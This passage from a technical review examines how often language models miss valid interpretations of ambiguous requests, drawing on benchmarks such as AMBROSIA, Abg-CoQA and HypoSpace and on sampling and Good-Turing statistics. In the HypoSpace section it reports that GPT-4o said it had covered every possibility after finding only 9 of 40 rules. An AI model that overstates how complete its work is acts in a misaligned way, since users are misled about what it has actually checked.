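For the untrained Qwen3 4B, the range is too wide to be useful. It answered only 22.0% of the unambiguous questions correctly, so faulty queries could explain all of its misses. Part of its gain from training must have come from writing better queries. But better queries don't explain the trained model's 32-point lead over GPT-5.4 at high effort on ambiguous questions, because its lead on unambiguous ones is only 6.5 points.

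Full coverage supports the same conclusion. If GPT-5.4 had listed every reading but written faulty queries for 17.8% of them, then with 2.3 readings per question, at most 41% of the questions would have had a faulty query. Full coverage would then have been at least 59%, but it was 16.0%.

Saparina and Lapata trained one version of IntentRL without repeating the ambiguous questions. It answered 84.5% of the unambiguous questions correctly, close to the standard model's 88.7%, but its full coverage was 9.2% instead of 74.1%. Since the two models write queries almost equally well, most of the difference in coverage must come from the readings they list.

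Faulty queries could still account for somewhat more than these estimates suggest, because writing several queries in one response may be harder than writing one, and because GPT-5.4 wrote about one and a half queries per unambiguous question, which gave it extra chances of a match. However, human annotators checked 92 of IntentRL's interpretations on AMBROSIA and judged 91.7% compatible with the accompanying queries, so at least in the trained model, the queries mostly follow the stated readings.

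The share of misses caused by faulty queries depends heavily on the kind of ambiguity. In the 2024 tests, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 90.4% of the unambiguous questions of the gym type but found only 41.5% of the readings of the ambiguous ones, so most of its misses there were readings it never proposed. For questions like the one about screenwriters and editors, it correctly answered 24.0% of the unambiguous versions and found 12.7% of the readings of the ambiguous ones. Nearly all of these misses could be failures to write the complex queries that such questions often need.

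### Passages and unfamiliar databases

Prompted models miss fewer readings when the question is about a passage of text. Abg-CoQA is a dataset of conversations about short passages. In one, the passage mentions a husband and a son, so "his" in "What is his name?" could refer to either. The test set has 123 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.21 valid answers each, and a small judge model checks whether an answer matches one of them.

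| Model on Abg-CoQA | Recall, ambiguous | Full coverage | Recall, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 62.3% | 45.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 66.2% | 50.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, after IntentRL | 78.1% | 61.0% | 90.9% |

Even after training, the model omitted at least one valid answer for 39% of the questions. Its higher recall also came with extra answers. On questions with only one reading, its precision was 40.7%, so it gave about two answers for each question that needed one.

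Abg-CoQA's key contains answers instead of interpretations, so a correct interpretation with a wrong answer counts as a miss. Saparina and Lapata found cases where the model stated a valid interpretation and then answered about a different person. They also found that the trained model sometimes wrote "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer. Some training keys accept that answer, so such a response can count as a found interpretation without stating any intent. The scores on unambiguous questions help less here than on AMBROSIA, because Abg-CoQA's unambiguous questions are separate questions, not spelled-out versions of the ambiguous ones.

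AmbiQT tests whether the training carries over to databases the model was not trained on. It has 1,954 questions, such as "List the ids of all students" for a database that records both an admission number and a roll number for each student. IntentRL, trained only on AMBROSIA, found 66.9% of the readings and reached full coverage of 49.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate reference answers, reached full coverage of 58.8% on AMBROSIA but only 9.1% on AmbiQT. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the model something more general about ambiguity.

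However, IntentRL's lead over larger models shrinks on AmbiQT. Qwen3 235B, prompted without extra training, reached a recall of 60.5% and a full coverage of 38.2%. IntentRL's lead over it in full coverage is 11 points, compared with 56 on AMBROSIA, so much of the advantage on AMBROSIA probably came from familiarity with that dataset's questions. Saparina and Lapata tested GPT-5.4 only on AMBROSIA because of the cost, so it's unknown whether IntentRL's lead over that model would shrink too.

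AmbiQT is also further from human intent than the other two datasets. Some of its ambiguity comes from tables that its creators copied and renamed, a method Saparina and Lapata criticise as unrealistic. A person who asks how many singers there are may not know that the database has one table for artists and another for performers. Listing both readings helps the software choose a table, but the person may not have had either table in mind.

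### Wants that users reveal later

Dataset authors and annotators supplied the readings in all these keys. Conversation logs can show what users themselves wanted, because people often reply to an answer with a correction or a further request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model and human checks to build a benchmark, ExpectBench, from a collection of 4.8 million real conversations in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*. They turned users' follow-up messages into 34,876 short statements of what the users had hoped to get, an average of 2.91 for each of 12,000 conversations.

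They then showed six models only the user's first message and asked them to predict those wants. They used a matching function that compares meanings to check whether a prediction covered a want. Each model made ten guesses, more than three times the number of wants in the average key, but even the best model missed around 60% of the wants. The models were GPT-4o and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so a current frontier model might do considerably better.

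This is much closer to human intent than a database question, but it's hard to generalise to everything a user wants. The key contains only wants that the first reply left unmet. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and gets one, they don't ask for it again, so the wants that are easiest to predict are mostly absent from the key. Some follow-ups probably also express wants that only arose when the user read the first reply. Both effects make 40% an underestimate of overall coverage. The key also leaves out users who gave up without replying, which would make 40% too high if their wants were unusually hard to predict.

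In another respect, 40% is too high. Each statement in the key describes one part of what a person wants, and as in the example of the refundable morning train, a candidate that omits one part doesn't cover the intent. If a user has three wants and each has an independent 40% chance of being on the list, all three will be on it only 6% of the time. Wants from the same conversation are probably easy or hard to predict together, which would put the true figure between 6% and 40%.

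Li and colleagues conclude that models disappoint users mainly because they fail to infer what users value. Their training experiment supports this only weakly. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the users' wants raised its average satisfaction score from 2.17 to 2.21 out of 5, and the same training did not change Mistral 7B's score of 2.39. Either the training taught the models little about predicting wants, or predicting them wasn't enough to produce better replies.

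### Hidden goals in planning puzzles

Researchers can know every goal exactly when the user is simulated. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) generated planning puzzles in which the user has two to six goals but gives a robot only some of them. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the robot might know that block 5 should end up on block 1, but not that the user also wants block 3 on block 4. The model is given the robot's goals, the starting positions as the robot and the user understand them, and the plan the user expects the robot to follow, and has to name all the user's goals. Each goal is a fact in a formal language, so the model's answers can be matched exactly against the user's goals.

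With the more successful of two prompts, Gemma 4 26B missed between 51% and 70% of the hidden goals and Qwen3.5 27B missed between 25% and 56%, depending on the type of puzzle. Qwen named every hidden goal and no others in 15% to 56% of puzzles. Its best results come from a type where only 66 of the 100 puzzles ran to completion, so they may be too favourable if the puzzles that dropped out were harder.

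Most of these misses are probably selection errors. The hidden goals are always among the facts that would be true at the end of the user's plan, so a model could cover them all by listing every such fact. Everyday requests don't come with such a list, which should make misses more likely. But people's unstated goals tend to follow common sense, which makes them easier to guess than the puzzle goals, which the generator hid at random. Each model also gave only its best guess for each puzzle, so these rates can't be read as miss rates for an assistant that keeps several candidate hypotheses for a scorer.

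### Goals inferred from screens and stories

Systems that observe a person's screen deal with real goals, but a complete list of those goals is hard to obtain. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, which infers long-term goals from screenshots and lets people correct them. Fourteen participants used it for a week, and 80% of their accuracy ratings for the goals it proposed were 1 or higher on a scale from −3 to +3. This is a form of precision, which doesn't account for missing goals. If Tempo listed only four of a person's ten long-term goals, the person might still rate all four as accurate. Participants also judged how well the whole set of goals represented them. This is closer to recall, although a set can seem representative even if an important goal is missing. Sapkota and colleagues found that organising behaviour into levels, from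 single actions up to long-term goals, improved these judgements.

Another proxy is even further from coverage. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) has a model label screen recordings with actions and intents, then measures how well each label predicts the next. Predictable labels suggest that the system has found some regular structure in the person's work, but every intent could still be wrong. If the system labeled every instance of "comparing prices" as "writing a report", the sequence would be exactly as predictable.

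A better answer key could come from people who say what they are doing while they do it. *GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark of people using software, uses this kind of narration along with the screen to label short-term goals, such as "finish trimming the clip". Narration would reveal some intents that are ambiguous from the screen alone. It would still omit goals that people don't think to mention, and those may be the ones a proposer is likely to miss.

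Tests of theory-of-mind systems, which infer what a character believes and wants, have exact answer keys but usually score only the final answer. Kim and colleagues tested thought-tracing on questions about the goal of a person searching a house. GPT-4o answered 39.8% of them correctly without thought-tracing and 37.8% with it. When asked to reason step by step, it answered 56.1% correctly without thought-tracing and 42.9% with it. These results don't show whether thought-tracing's four hypotheses included the right goal. The model that answers the question also reads the original story, so its answer can be right or wrong whether or not the right goal is among them. Measuring a miss rate for Zhang and colleagues' AutoToM would require the list of hypotheses from before the system discards unlikely ones.

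Success rates for household assistants, such as REVOIR's, don't set an upper or lower limit on coverage, because an assistant can satisfy an unlisted preference by luck or fail to act on a listed one.

None of these figures measures how often a real person's goal was missing from the candidates of a complete propose-and-score system. To measure this, an experimenter would save the candidate set before scoring and ask each person to write down their goal before seeing the list, since people may accept a plausible candidate that isn't quite what they meant. Even a study of 100 people would narrow the range considerably. If 20 of them found their goal missing, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 13% to 29%.

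## What additional samples recover

When a proposer misses an intent, the simplest remedy is to run it again and add the new outputs to the candidate set. How well this works depends on the intent's proposal probability $p$, the chance that one draw yields the intent in any phrasing the matching rule accepts.

### The chance of finding one intent

Suppose every draw uses the same prompt and settings, and no draw depends on the others. One draw misses the intent with probability $1-p$, and all $N$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

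$$P(\text{found in } N \text{ draws}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Proposal probability | 10 draws | 50 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For small $p$, the chance of missing an intent in $N$ draws, $(1-p)^N$, is close to $e^{-pN}$. A 95% chance of finding the intent therefore takes about $3/p$ draws, which is 60 for $p = 0.05$ and 3,000 for $p = 0.001$. Fifty draws recover intents that the proposer produces occasionally, but few of those it almost never produces.

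If the proposer writes five intents in each response, one draw is a whole response, and $p$ is the chance that the intent appears anywhere in it. With greedy decoding, which Kim and colleagues used for thought-tracing, every draw should be the same, so $p$ is 0 or 1 and more draws add no new intents.

### Easy cases and impossible cases

Coverage over a set of requests is the average of this formula over cases with different values of $p$. Using the average $p$ instead gives the wrong answer. Suppose the true intent has $p = 0.2$ in half the cases and $p = 0$ in the other half. The average is 0.1, and with that value in every case, twenty draws would cover $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The actual coverage is

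$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.8^{20}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.49$$

Coverage can never pass 50%, because further draws only repeat intents in the half that was already easy.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, among all mixtures with the same average $p$, coverage after two or more draws is highest when $p$ is the same in every case. Adding draws never lowers coverage, which approaches one minus the share of cases with $p = 0$.

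A few draws per case reveal little about this limit. In the example, two draws cover 18% of cases, and they would cover 19% if every case had $p = 0.1$. Replacing the impossible half with cases at $p = 0.001$ raises coverage only from 49% to 50% after twenty draws, but from 50% to 99.7% after 5,000. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, in general, $n$ draws per problem don't determine coverage at budgets larger than $n$, even with an unlimited number of problems, unless the researcher assumes something about how $p$ is distributed.

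### Mathematics problems sampled ten thousand times

The largest experiments on repeated sampling use problems whose answers a program can check. Their usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues showed that this share can keep rising over thousands of attempts.

Bay and Yearick reanalysed the records of that experiment. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Meta's Llama 3 8B gave a correct answer in 27% of attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it solved 98% of the problems at least once. The larger Llama 3 70B was right in 48% of attempts but also solved 98% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, so the two models could eventually solve nearly the same problems.

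These are large gains, but they came much more slowly than the average success rate suggests. If Llama 3 8B had a 27% chance on every problem, thirteen attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), by Schaeffer and colleagues, traces the slow rise to problems with very small success rates. The chance of missing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, $N$. But if enough problems are very hard, the average miss rate falls only as a power law, roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result for any distribution of the per-attempt success rate $p$ that follows a power law near zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the miss rate takes four times as many attempts, and cutting it to a quarter takes sixteen times as many.

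The derivations assume that $p$ is fixed for each problem, which seems to be a good approximation. Bay and Yearick examined five sessions in which a small Llama model answered 500 MATH problems 256 times each. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce.

Other experiments have found plateaus. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found that going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples solved no additional problems. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) also reports that many AIME 2025 problems were either solvable at the first attempt or still hard after many. A problem that 13,312 samples fail to solve may still have a nonzero $p$, but by the $3/p$ rule $p$ is probably below about 0.0002, which is effectively zero for an assistant drawing ten or fifty candidates.

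### Training that makes rare answers rarer

Many current models have been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. This training can make a model more likely to succeed in one attempt while lowering its coverage over many attempts.

| Model | $p$, problem A | $p$, problem B | Coverage, 1 draw | Coverage, 4 draws | Coverage, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
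| Before training | 0.5 | 0.02 | 26% | 51% | 93% |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.002 | 48% | 50% | 59% |

Training nearly doubles accuracy on the first attempt, but the untrained model has higher coverage with four or more draws. A proposer that writes five to twenty candidates is within that range.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such reversals mainly to problems that the original model solves only occasionally. Training can do little harm on problems the model never solves, but on those it occasionally solves, it can make the model settle on a wrong approach and lose the correct one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as reweighting strategies that the model uses across many problems. It proves that once these strategies are specialised, any update that raises average first-attempt success must lower success on some problem. Coverage at large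 sampling budgets falls if these losses reach the hardest problems.

Researchers still disagree about whether this limit is inherent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training often fails to expand the set of problems a model can solve given many attempts, because training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem is wrong. But it argues that training with a curriculum can expand that set beyond what the original model could solve.

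The effect of reinforcement learning on recall also depends on what is rewarded. Saparina and Lapata's IntentRL uses reinforcement learning too, but it raised recall because it rewards the whole list of readings. Standard training rewards single answers, so once one answer reliably earns the reward, keeping a second valid answer doesn't increase it. A designer therefore can't infer a proposer's coverage from its accuracy on mathematics or code, and a less accurate model might even list more intents.

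### Why intents may behave differently

The mathematics results probably overstate how much additional samples would help with intents. One reason is that a program can pick the single correct solution out of 10,000, but only the user could do that for intents. The user won't read 10,000 candidates, so the scorer has to choose. In the 500-problem test, Bay and Yearick found a correct answer among the 256 samples for 88% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%, a figure that had levelled off after about 64 samples. A scorer that uses evidence from the user can do better than choosing the most common answer, but it also has to distinguish the true intent from every additional wrong candidate.

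Another reason is that pass@k measures only whether at least one of k samples succeeds. For an ambiguous request, a rising pass@k curve is therefore evidence that more samples help find at least one valid intent, but not evidence about recall.

A model can also reach a correct number in more ways than it can reach an unusual intent. Many school problems have a small whole number as the answer, so flawed reasoning sometimes produces it, and a few such accidents in 10,000 attempts are enough for the samples to include it. An unusual intent may depend on a fact that isn't in the prompt. For example, someone may want a folder cleaned up because a colleague will take over the project tomorrow. A proposer might propose this intent, but the chance could easily be one in a million.

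### Ten separate answers to an ambiguous question

Saparina and Lapata tested repeated sampling on ambiguous questions. They gave the untrained Qwen3 4B an ordinary prompt that asked for one answer and didn't mention ambiguity, sampled the model once, five times or ten times, and pooled the answers. For comparison, they also prompted the model to consider different readings and list up to five answers in a single response. Neither prompt asked for written interpretations, so the scores differ slightly from those for the lists of interpretations described earlier.

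| Method | AMBROSIA, recall | AMBROSIA, full coverage | Abg-CoQA, recall | Abg-CoQA, full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 21.2% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| Five separate answers | 24.2% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 17.9% |
| Ten separate answers | 24.2% | 0.0% | 43.8% | 18.7% |
| One list of up to five answers | 23.8% | 2.3% | 58.5% | 35.8% |

On AMBROSIA's database questions, the second five samples recovered nothing. All ten samples together did not produce a complete set of readings for any of the 131 questions. If the true rate of full coverage were above about 2.3%, the chance of finding no complete sets would be less than 5%.

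On the unambiguous questions, ten samples raised recall from 56.3% to 66.7%, about 10 points, compared with 3 points on the ambiguous questions. Further attempts evidently gave the model more chances to write a working query for the reading it had already chosen. Faulty queries can't explain the zero rate of full coverage on the ambiguous questions. If the model had tried every reading and succeeded on each as often as it did on the unambiguous questions, it would have fully covered very roughly 40% of the ambiguous ones. The model must have been very unlikely to propose most of the alternative readings.

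On Abg-CoQA's questions about passages, more samples helped somewhat, but one list still contained far more valid answers than ten separate samples. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a model writing a list can use its earlier answers to produce different ones, while separate samples are generated without access to each other. That is plausible, but the list prompt also told the model to look for ambiguity. An experiment that repeatedly sampled the list prompt and pooled the lists would separate the two effects.

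On AMBROSIA, the list and the separate samples had almost the same recall, and the only difference in the list's favor was the three questions it covered completely. The test used one small model at one sampling setting, and larger models might spread their answers over more readings.

Models' answers are similarly concentrated on puzzles with more than one solution. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removes clues from 48 logic puzzles until two, three or four solutions remain, then counts how often models give each one. With two solutions and 32 valid draws, even an unbiased sampler would give the more frequent solution about 57% of the time on average. The models' answers are more concentrated than this kind of baseline, although the other solutions are recoverable.

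### HypoSpace and its complete answer keys

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, measured coverage on puzzles small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. There are three tasks:

- **Causal graphs.** The model reads what happened when an experimenter disturbed individual parts of a system, for example that disturbing C changed B. It proposes diagrams of causes and effects that fit all the results.
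- **Block structures.** The model sees which squares of a grid contain blocks when viewed from above, and proposes three-dimensional structures in which no block floats. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one to three blocks high, there are 27 valid structures.
- **Genetic rules.** The model reads whether each parent has a trait and whether the offspring does, and proposes logical rules such as "the mother has it and the father doesn't".

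Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery, a form of recall, is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model proposes. In the main tests, the model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses, so it reaches 100% recovery only if every proposal is both valid and new.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models, all released by August 2025. The table gives validity and then recovery at the hardest setting of each task.

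| Model | Causal graphs | Block structures | Genetic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 99% | 100%, 99% | 65%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100%, 99% | 100%, 95% | 52%, 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 41%, 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98%, 80% | 99%, 85% | 41%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59%, 51% | 62%, 49% | 37%, 24% |
| GPT-4o | 73%, 7% | 19%, 14% | 68%, 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10%, 2% | 11%, 6% | 67%, 11% |

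Validity is a poor guide to coverage. On causal graphs, nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's proposals fitted the data, but it kept proposing the same few graphs and found only 7% of the valid ones. The strongest models handled two of the tasks almost perfectly at these sizes, but when Chen and colleagues enlarged the hypothesis spaces, recovery fell to between 58% and 79% while validity stayed at 100%.

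Their theory explains this pattern by concentration. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the proposer's probability lies on $K$ favourite hypotheses. The favourites contribute at most $K$ distinct results. On average, $N(1-\alpha)$ of the draws fall elsewhere, and each of those adds at most one more. The expected number of distinct hypotheses is therefore at most

$$K + N(1-\alpha)$$

If a model puts 95% of its probability on ten hypotheses, 100 samples contain at most 15 distinct hypotheses on average, and 300 samples contain at most 25.

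The experiments don't match the theory's assumptions, however. The theory treats the proposals as independent draws from one distribution, but each prompt in the experiments includes the model's earlier proposals. This makes a large difference. The best possible independent proposer would give each of the 27 block structures the same probability, and after 27 draws it would recover

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{27}\right)^{27} = 64\%$$

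on average. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered between 95% and 100%, and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 85%. They could do this only because they saw the earlier proposals and avoided repeating them. The bound itself doesn't strictly need independence, since it holds whenever each draw has at least an $\alpha$ chance of landing on a favourite. But a prompt that shows the model its favourites is likely to reduce that chance as the run goes on.

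HypoSpace therefore measures how well a model can extend a visible list. Its results are more relevant to a proposer whose prompt includes its previous candidates than to one that samples the same prompt repeatedly. They probably overstate what independent sampling would recover with the same budget.

### A tripled budget and a fall in recovery

Chen and colleagues also let three models make three times as many proposals. Recovery fell by 1.4 points for one model, rose by 1.8 for another, and fell by 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a baseline of 47.4%. Tripling the number of proposals apparently reduced Gemini's recovery by about a fifth.

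Extra independent draws can't cause such a fall in expectation. Within a single run, recovery can't fall at all, because a valid hypothesis remains found whatever the model proposes later. Chen and colleagues mention more duplicates or a loss of validity as possible reasons, and their appendix doesn't explain further. Both would lower the share of useful proposals, but neither can lower recovery, which is measured against the fixed number of valid hypotheses. Showing the model its earlier proposals doesn't explain the fall either, unless the larger budget also changed the early prompts, for example by telling the model how many hypotheses to produce.

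The most likely explanation is variation between separate runs. Claude Opus 4 recovered 23.8% in the main test of genetic rules but 17.1% in another at a temperature of 0.7, and the reported budget changes are measured against the main test. If one model's score can move by nearly 7 points between tests, we can conclude little from a change of 1 or 2 points, and even a fall of 10 is weak evidence. Tripling the number of proposals doesn't seem to have brought a large gain, but the budget test could easily have missed a gain of several points.

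A better design would compare budgets within the same outputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) does this by collecting a pool of up to 64 or 512 responses per prompt and calculating the average number of distinct solution types in a random subset of each size. If the pool contains $N$ responses and $n_m$ of them use solution type $m$, a random subset of $k$ responses contains on average

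$$\sum_m \left(1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{N-n_m-i}{N-i}\right)$$

distinct types. The product is the chance that the subset misses type $m$. A type that appears once in 64 responses, for example, has a 5 in 64 chance of appearing in a subset of five. Because each term can only grow with $k$, this method can't produce a spurious fall. When prompts include earlier proposals, the order matters and random subsets no longer represent real runs, but an experimenter can simply record recovery after each proposal in one long run.

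### Hypotheses that no model recovered

The clearest evidence of a limit in HypoSpace comes from splitting the genetic rules by length. At the hardest setting, all seven models had 0% baseline recovery of rules with four or five logical operators. For rules with up to three operators, recovery ranged from 17% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68% for GPT-5. Comparing these scores with the overall scores implies that around 30% of the valid rules had four or five operators. A proposer that never reached those rules would recover no more than about 70% of the valid rules, however many samples it drew, just as the mixed population's coverage stops at 50%.

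On the other tasks, the models favor simple hypotheses but still propose some complex ones. On causal graphs, Claude Opus 4 found 71% of the graphs with up to three arrows and 36% of the larger ones, while GPT-5 found nearly all of both.

Models can also stop before they have found everything. Chen and colleagues gave three models a puzzle with 40 valid genetic rules and asked them to explain their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that it had covered all the possibilities, so a model's statement that its list is complete seems unreliable, at least on this puzzle.

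However, many of the missing complex rules would not be separate intents. HypoSpace merges rules that differ only in order, grouping or simple repetition, but it keeps other logically equivalent rules apart. "Mother" and "mother, and either mother or father" always give the same result, yet they count as two hypotheses. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 patterns of results, and "and", "or" and "not" can express 14 of them with three operators or fewer. Most complex rules therefore duplicate the behaviour of a simpler one. A geneticist might care which mechanism is at work, but an assistant would act identically on two equivalent instructions. The 0% shows that extra proposals can leave a whole region untouched, but not that models miss 30% of the intents that matter.

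### Raising the probability of rare candidates

When $p$ is tiny, increasing it helps far more than adding draws. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its choices, is one way to do this. At temperature $T$, an option with original probability $q_i$ gets the probability

$$q_i(T) = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three intents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the rarest intent's probability rises to 0.024, and the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of finding it falls from about 3,000 to about 120. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability drops to 0.00006, and about 50,000 draws are needed. In a real model, temperature acts on each word or word fragment, so its effect on a whole intent is harder to calculate. High temperatures also produce more nonsense.

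Other sampling settings can turn a small probability into zero. Saparina and Lapata sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 with two cut-offs. At each step, the model chose from at most the 20 likeliest word fragments, and only from the smallest group that together had at least 80% of the probability. If a fragment that leads to the obvious reading has a probability of 85%, the model always chooses it. An alternative reading that depends on a different fragment at that point then has $p = 0$, even though the model gives it some probability without the cut-offs. The model's developers recommend these settings, so an assistant may well use them by default.

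Varying the temperature can recover answers that repeated sampling at one temperature doesn't. In the AIME experiment where 13,312 samples solved no new problems, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* reports a 6.67% improvement from sampling at several temperatures. That is probably two more of the competition's 30 problems. Some problems remained unsolved at every temperature.

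Chen and colleagues also tried different temperatures on HypoSpace, but the variation between their tests makes small effects hard to interpret. Their other approach, stratified decoding, directly targets the neglected regions. Stratified sampling divides a population into groups and samples each separately, so common members can't take up all the samples. For the genetic rules, a designer could request rules with one operator, then two, and so on up to five. A rule with almost no chance of appearing under the general prompt might have a reasonable chance among rules of the same length.

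The approach depends on knowing the groups in advance. The number of operators is part of HypoSpace's definition, but a request like "clean up this folder" has no predefined groups. A designer could divide the possible intents by action, such as deleting, moving or renaming, and draw ten candidates for each. This would probably find the backup intent from the folder example, because moving would get ten candidates of its own. It would not help a person who wants the folder's sharing permissions fixed before a colleague opens it, unless the designer had included a group for permissions.

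## Estimating what the samples have missed

An assistant in use has no answer key, so it can't check whether its candidate set contains the user's intent. It can, however, apply a long-established statistical method to its own samples, using the rare outcomes to estimate how much remains unseen. This gives a fair estimate of what the assistant might still generate, but not of what the user might want.

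### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of the outcomes that haven't appeared in it, which is also the chance that the next draw will be new. If $p_i$ is the proposal probability of intent $i$ and $S$ is the set of intents drawn so far, the missing mass is the sum of $p_i$ over every intent outside $S$.

The statistician I. J. Good published the usual estimate in 1953. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, it came out of work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. If $N_1$ outcomes appear exactly once in $n$ draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

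$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose 20 draws give intent A 12 times, intent B 7 times and intent C once. Only C appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 1/20, or 5%.

Outcomes seen once are informative because they only just made it into the sample. Intent $i$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all intents and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

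The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ draws, because each $p_i$ counts only if all $n-1$ draws missed intent $i$. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, uses the same identity for the words that follow a given context.

The estimate is therefore almost exactly right on average, but a single estimate from 20 draws is noisy. Suppose the proposer gives A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%. In about 38% of runs, C appears once and the estimate is 5%, although the missing mass is zero. In about 36% of runs, C doesn't appear and the estimate is usually 0%, although the missing mass is 5%.

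There is also a general limit on the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true missing mass. For 20 draws and 95% confidence, this comes to 1.18, which is no help because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 2,600 draws. This is a worst case, and typical errors are much smaller.

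The formula also assumes independent draws. If a proposer writes one list of five different intents, each appears exactly once, so treating them as five draws gives an estimate of 100% missing, even if the list is complete. The same problem arises when the prompt shows the proposer its earlier candidates and asks for new ones.

The estimate also depends on how the system merges duplicates. If C is a rewording of A, the estimate in the example should be 0%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that grouping outputs by wording leaves paraphrases separate, which adds outcomes seen once and makes the estimate too high. Merging intents that differ in substance can make it too low.

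### An exhausted proposer and an uncovered user

The missing mass is a probability under the proposer's distribution. An assistant needs a different number, the probability that the user's intent is unseen. Let $w_i$ be the share of users who hold intent $i$. The two quantities are

$$\sum_{i \notin S} p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i \notin S} w_i$$

Good-Turing estimates only the first. Suppose the 20 draws and the users compare like this:

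| Intent | Draws out of 20 | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 10% |
| D | 0 | 30% |

The Good-Turing estimate is still 5%, but 30% of users have an intent that isn't on the list. If the proposer never generates D, further draws will bring the estimate down towards 0% while the share of users whose intent is missing stays at 30%. The estimate doesn't account for D because the samples don't depend on how many users want it.

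Repetition among samples therefore shows that the proposer has run out of new hypotheses, but the list may still be incomplete. On AMBROSIA, for example, repeated sampling stopped adding valid readings before it had fully covered any question. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* describes an estimate near zero as a sign that sampling "has closed its space", which is reasonable if "its space" means whatever this model generates with this prompt and these settings.

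Good-Turing works better in biology, where scientists have used counts of rare species to estimate how many species they haven't yet caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that even there, people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones. But biologists sample the population they're asking about. Sampling a proposer to learn about users means sampling a different population, like trapping moths in one forest to estimate the unseen species in another.

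A high estimate isn't reliable evidence of a missed intent either. If ten of twenty draws give B and the other ten each give a different far-fetched intent, the estimate is 50%, even if every user wants B. The chance that another draw gives a new intent is sure to equal the share of users whose intent is missing only if the proposer generates each intent as often as users hold it.

If the sample consists of users' intents, the formula can estimate the chance that the next user will want something no earlier user did. If a designer records what 500 users wanted and 40 intents appear exactly once, that chance is roughly 8%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) similarly applies Good-Turing reasoning to the situations that a deployed system encounters rather than to a model's own outputs. Applying it to intents requires finding out what each user actually wanted, and the estimate still doesn't show whether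 the proposer would have generated those intents.

### Testing the estimate on questions with known answers

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) tested whether samples reveal that the right answer is missing from them. The test used 2,104 questions from six datasets and five open models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each question, a model wrote five rewordings or clarifications and answered each one ten times, giving 50 samples. Azizi then compared how well several scores distinguished questions whose right answer was among the samples from those whose right answer was missing.

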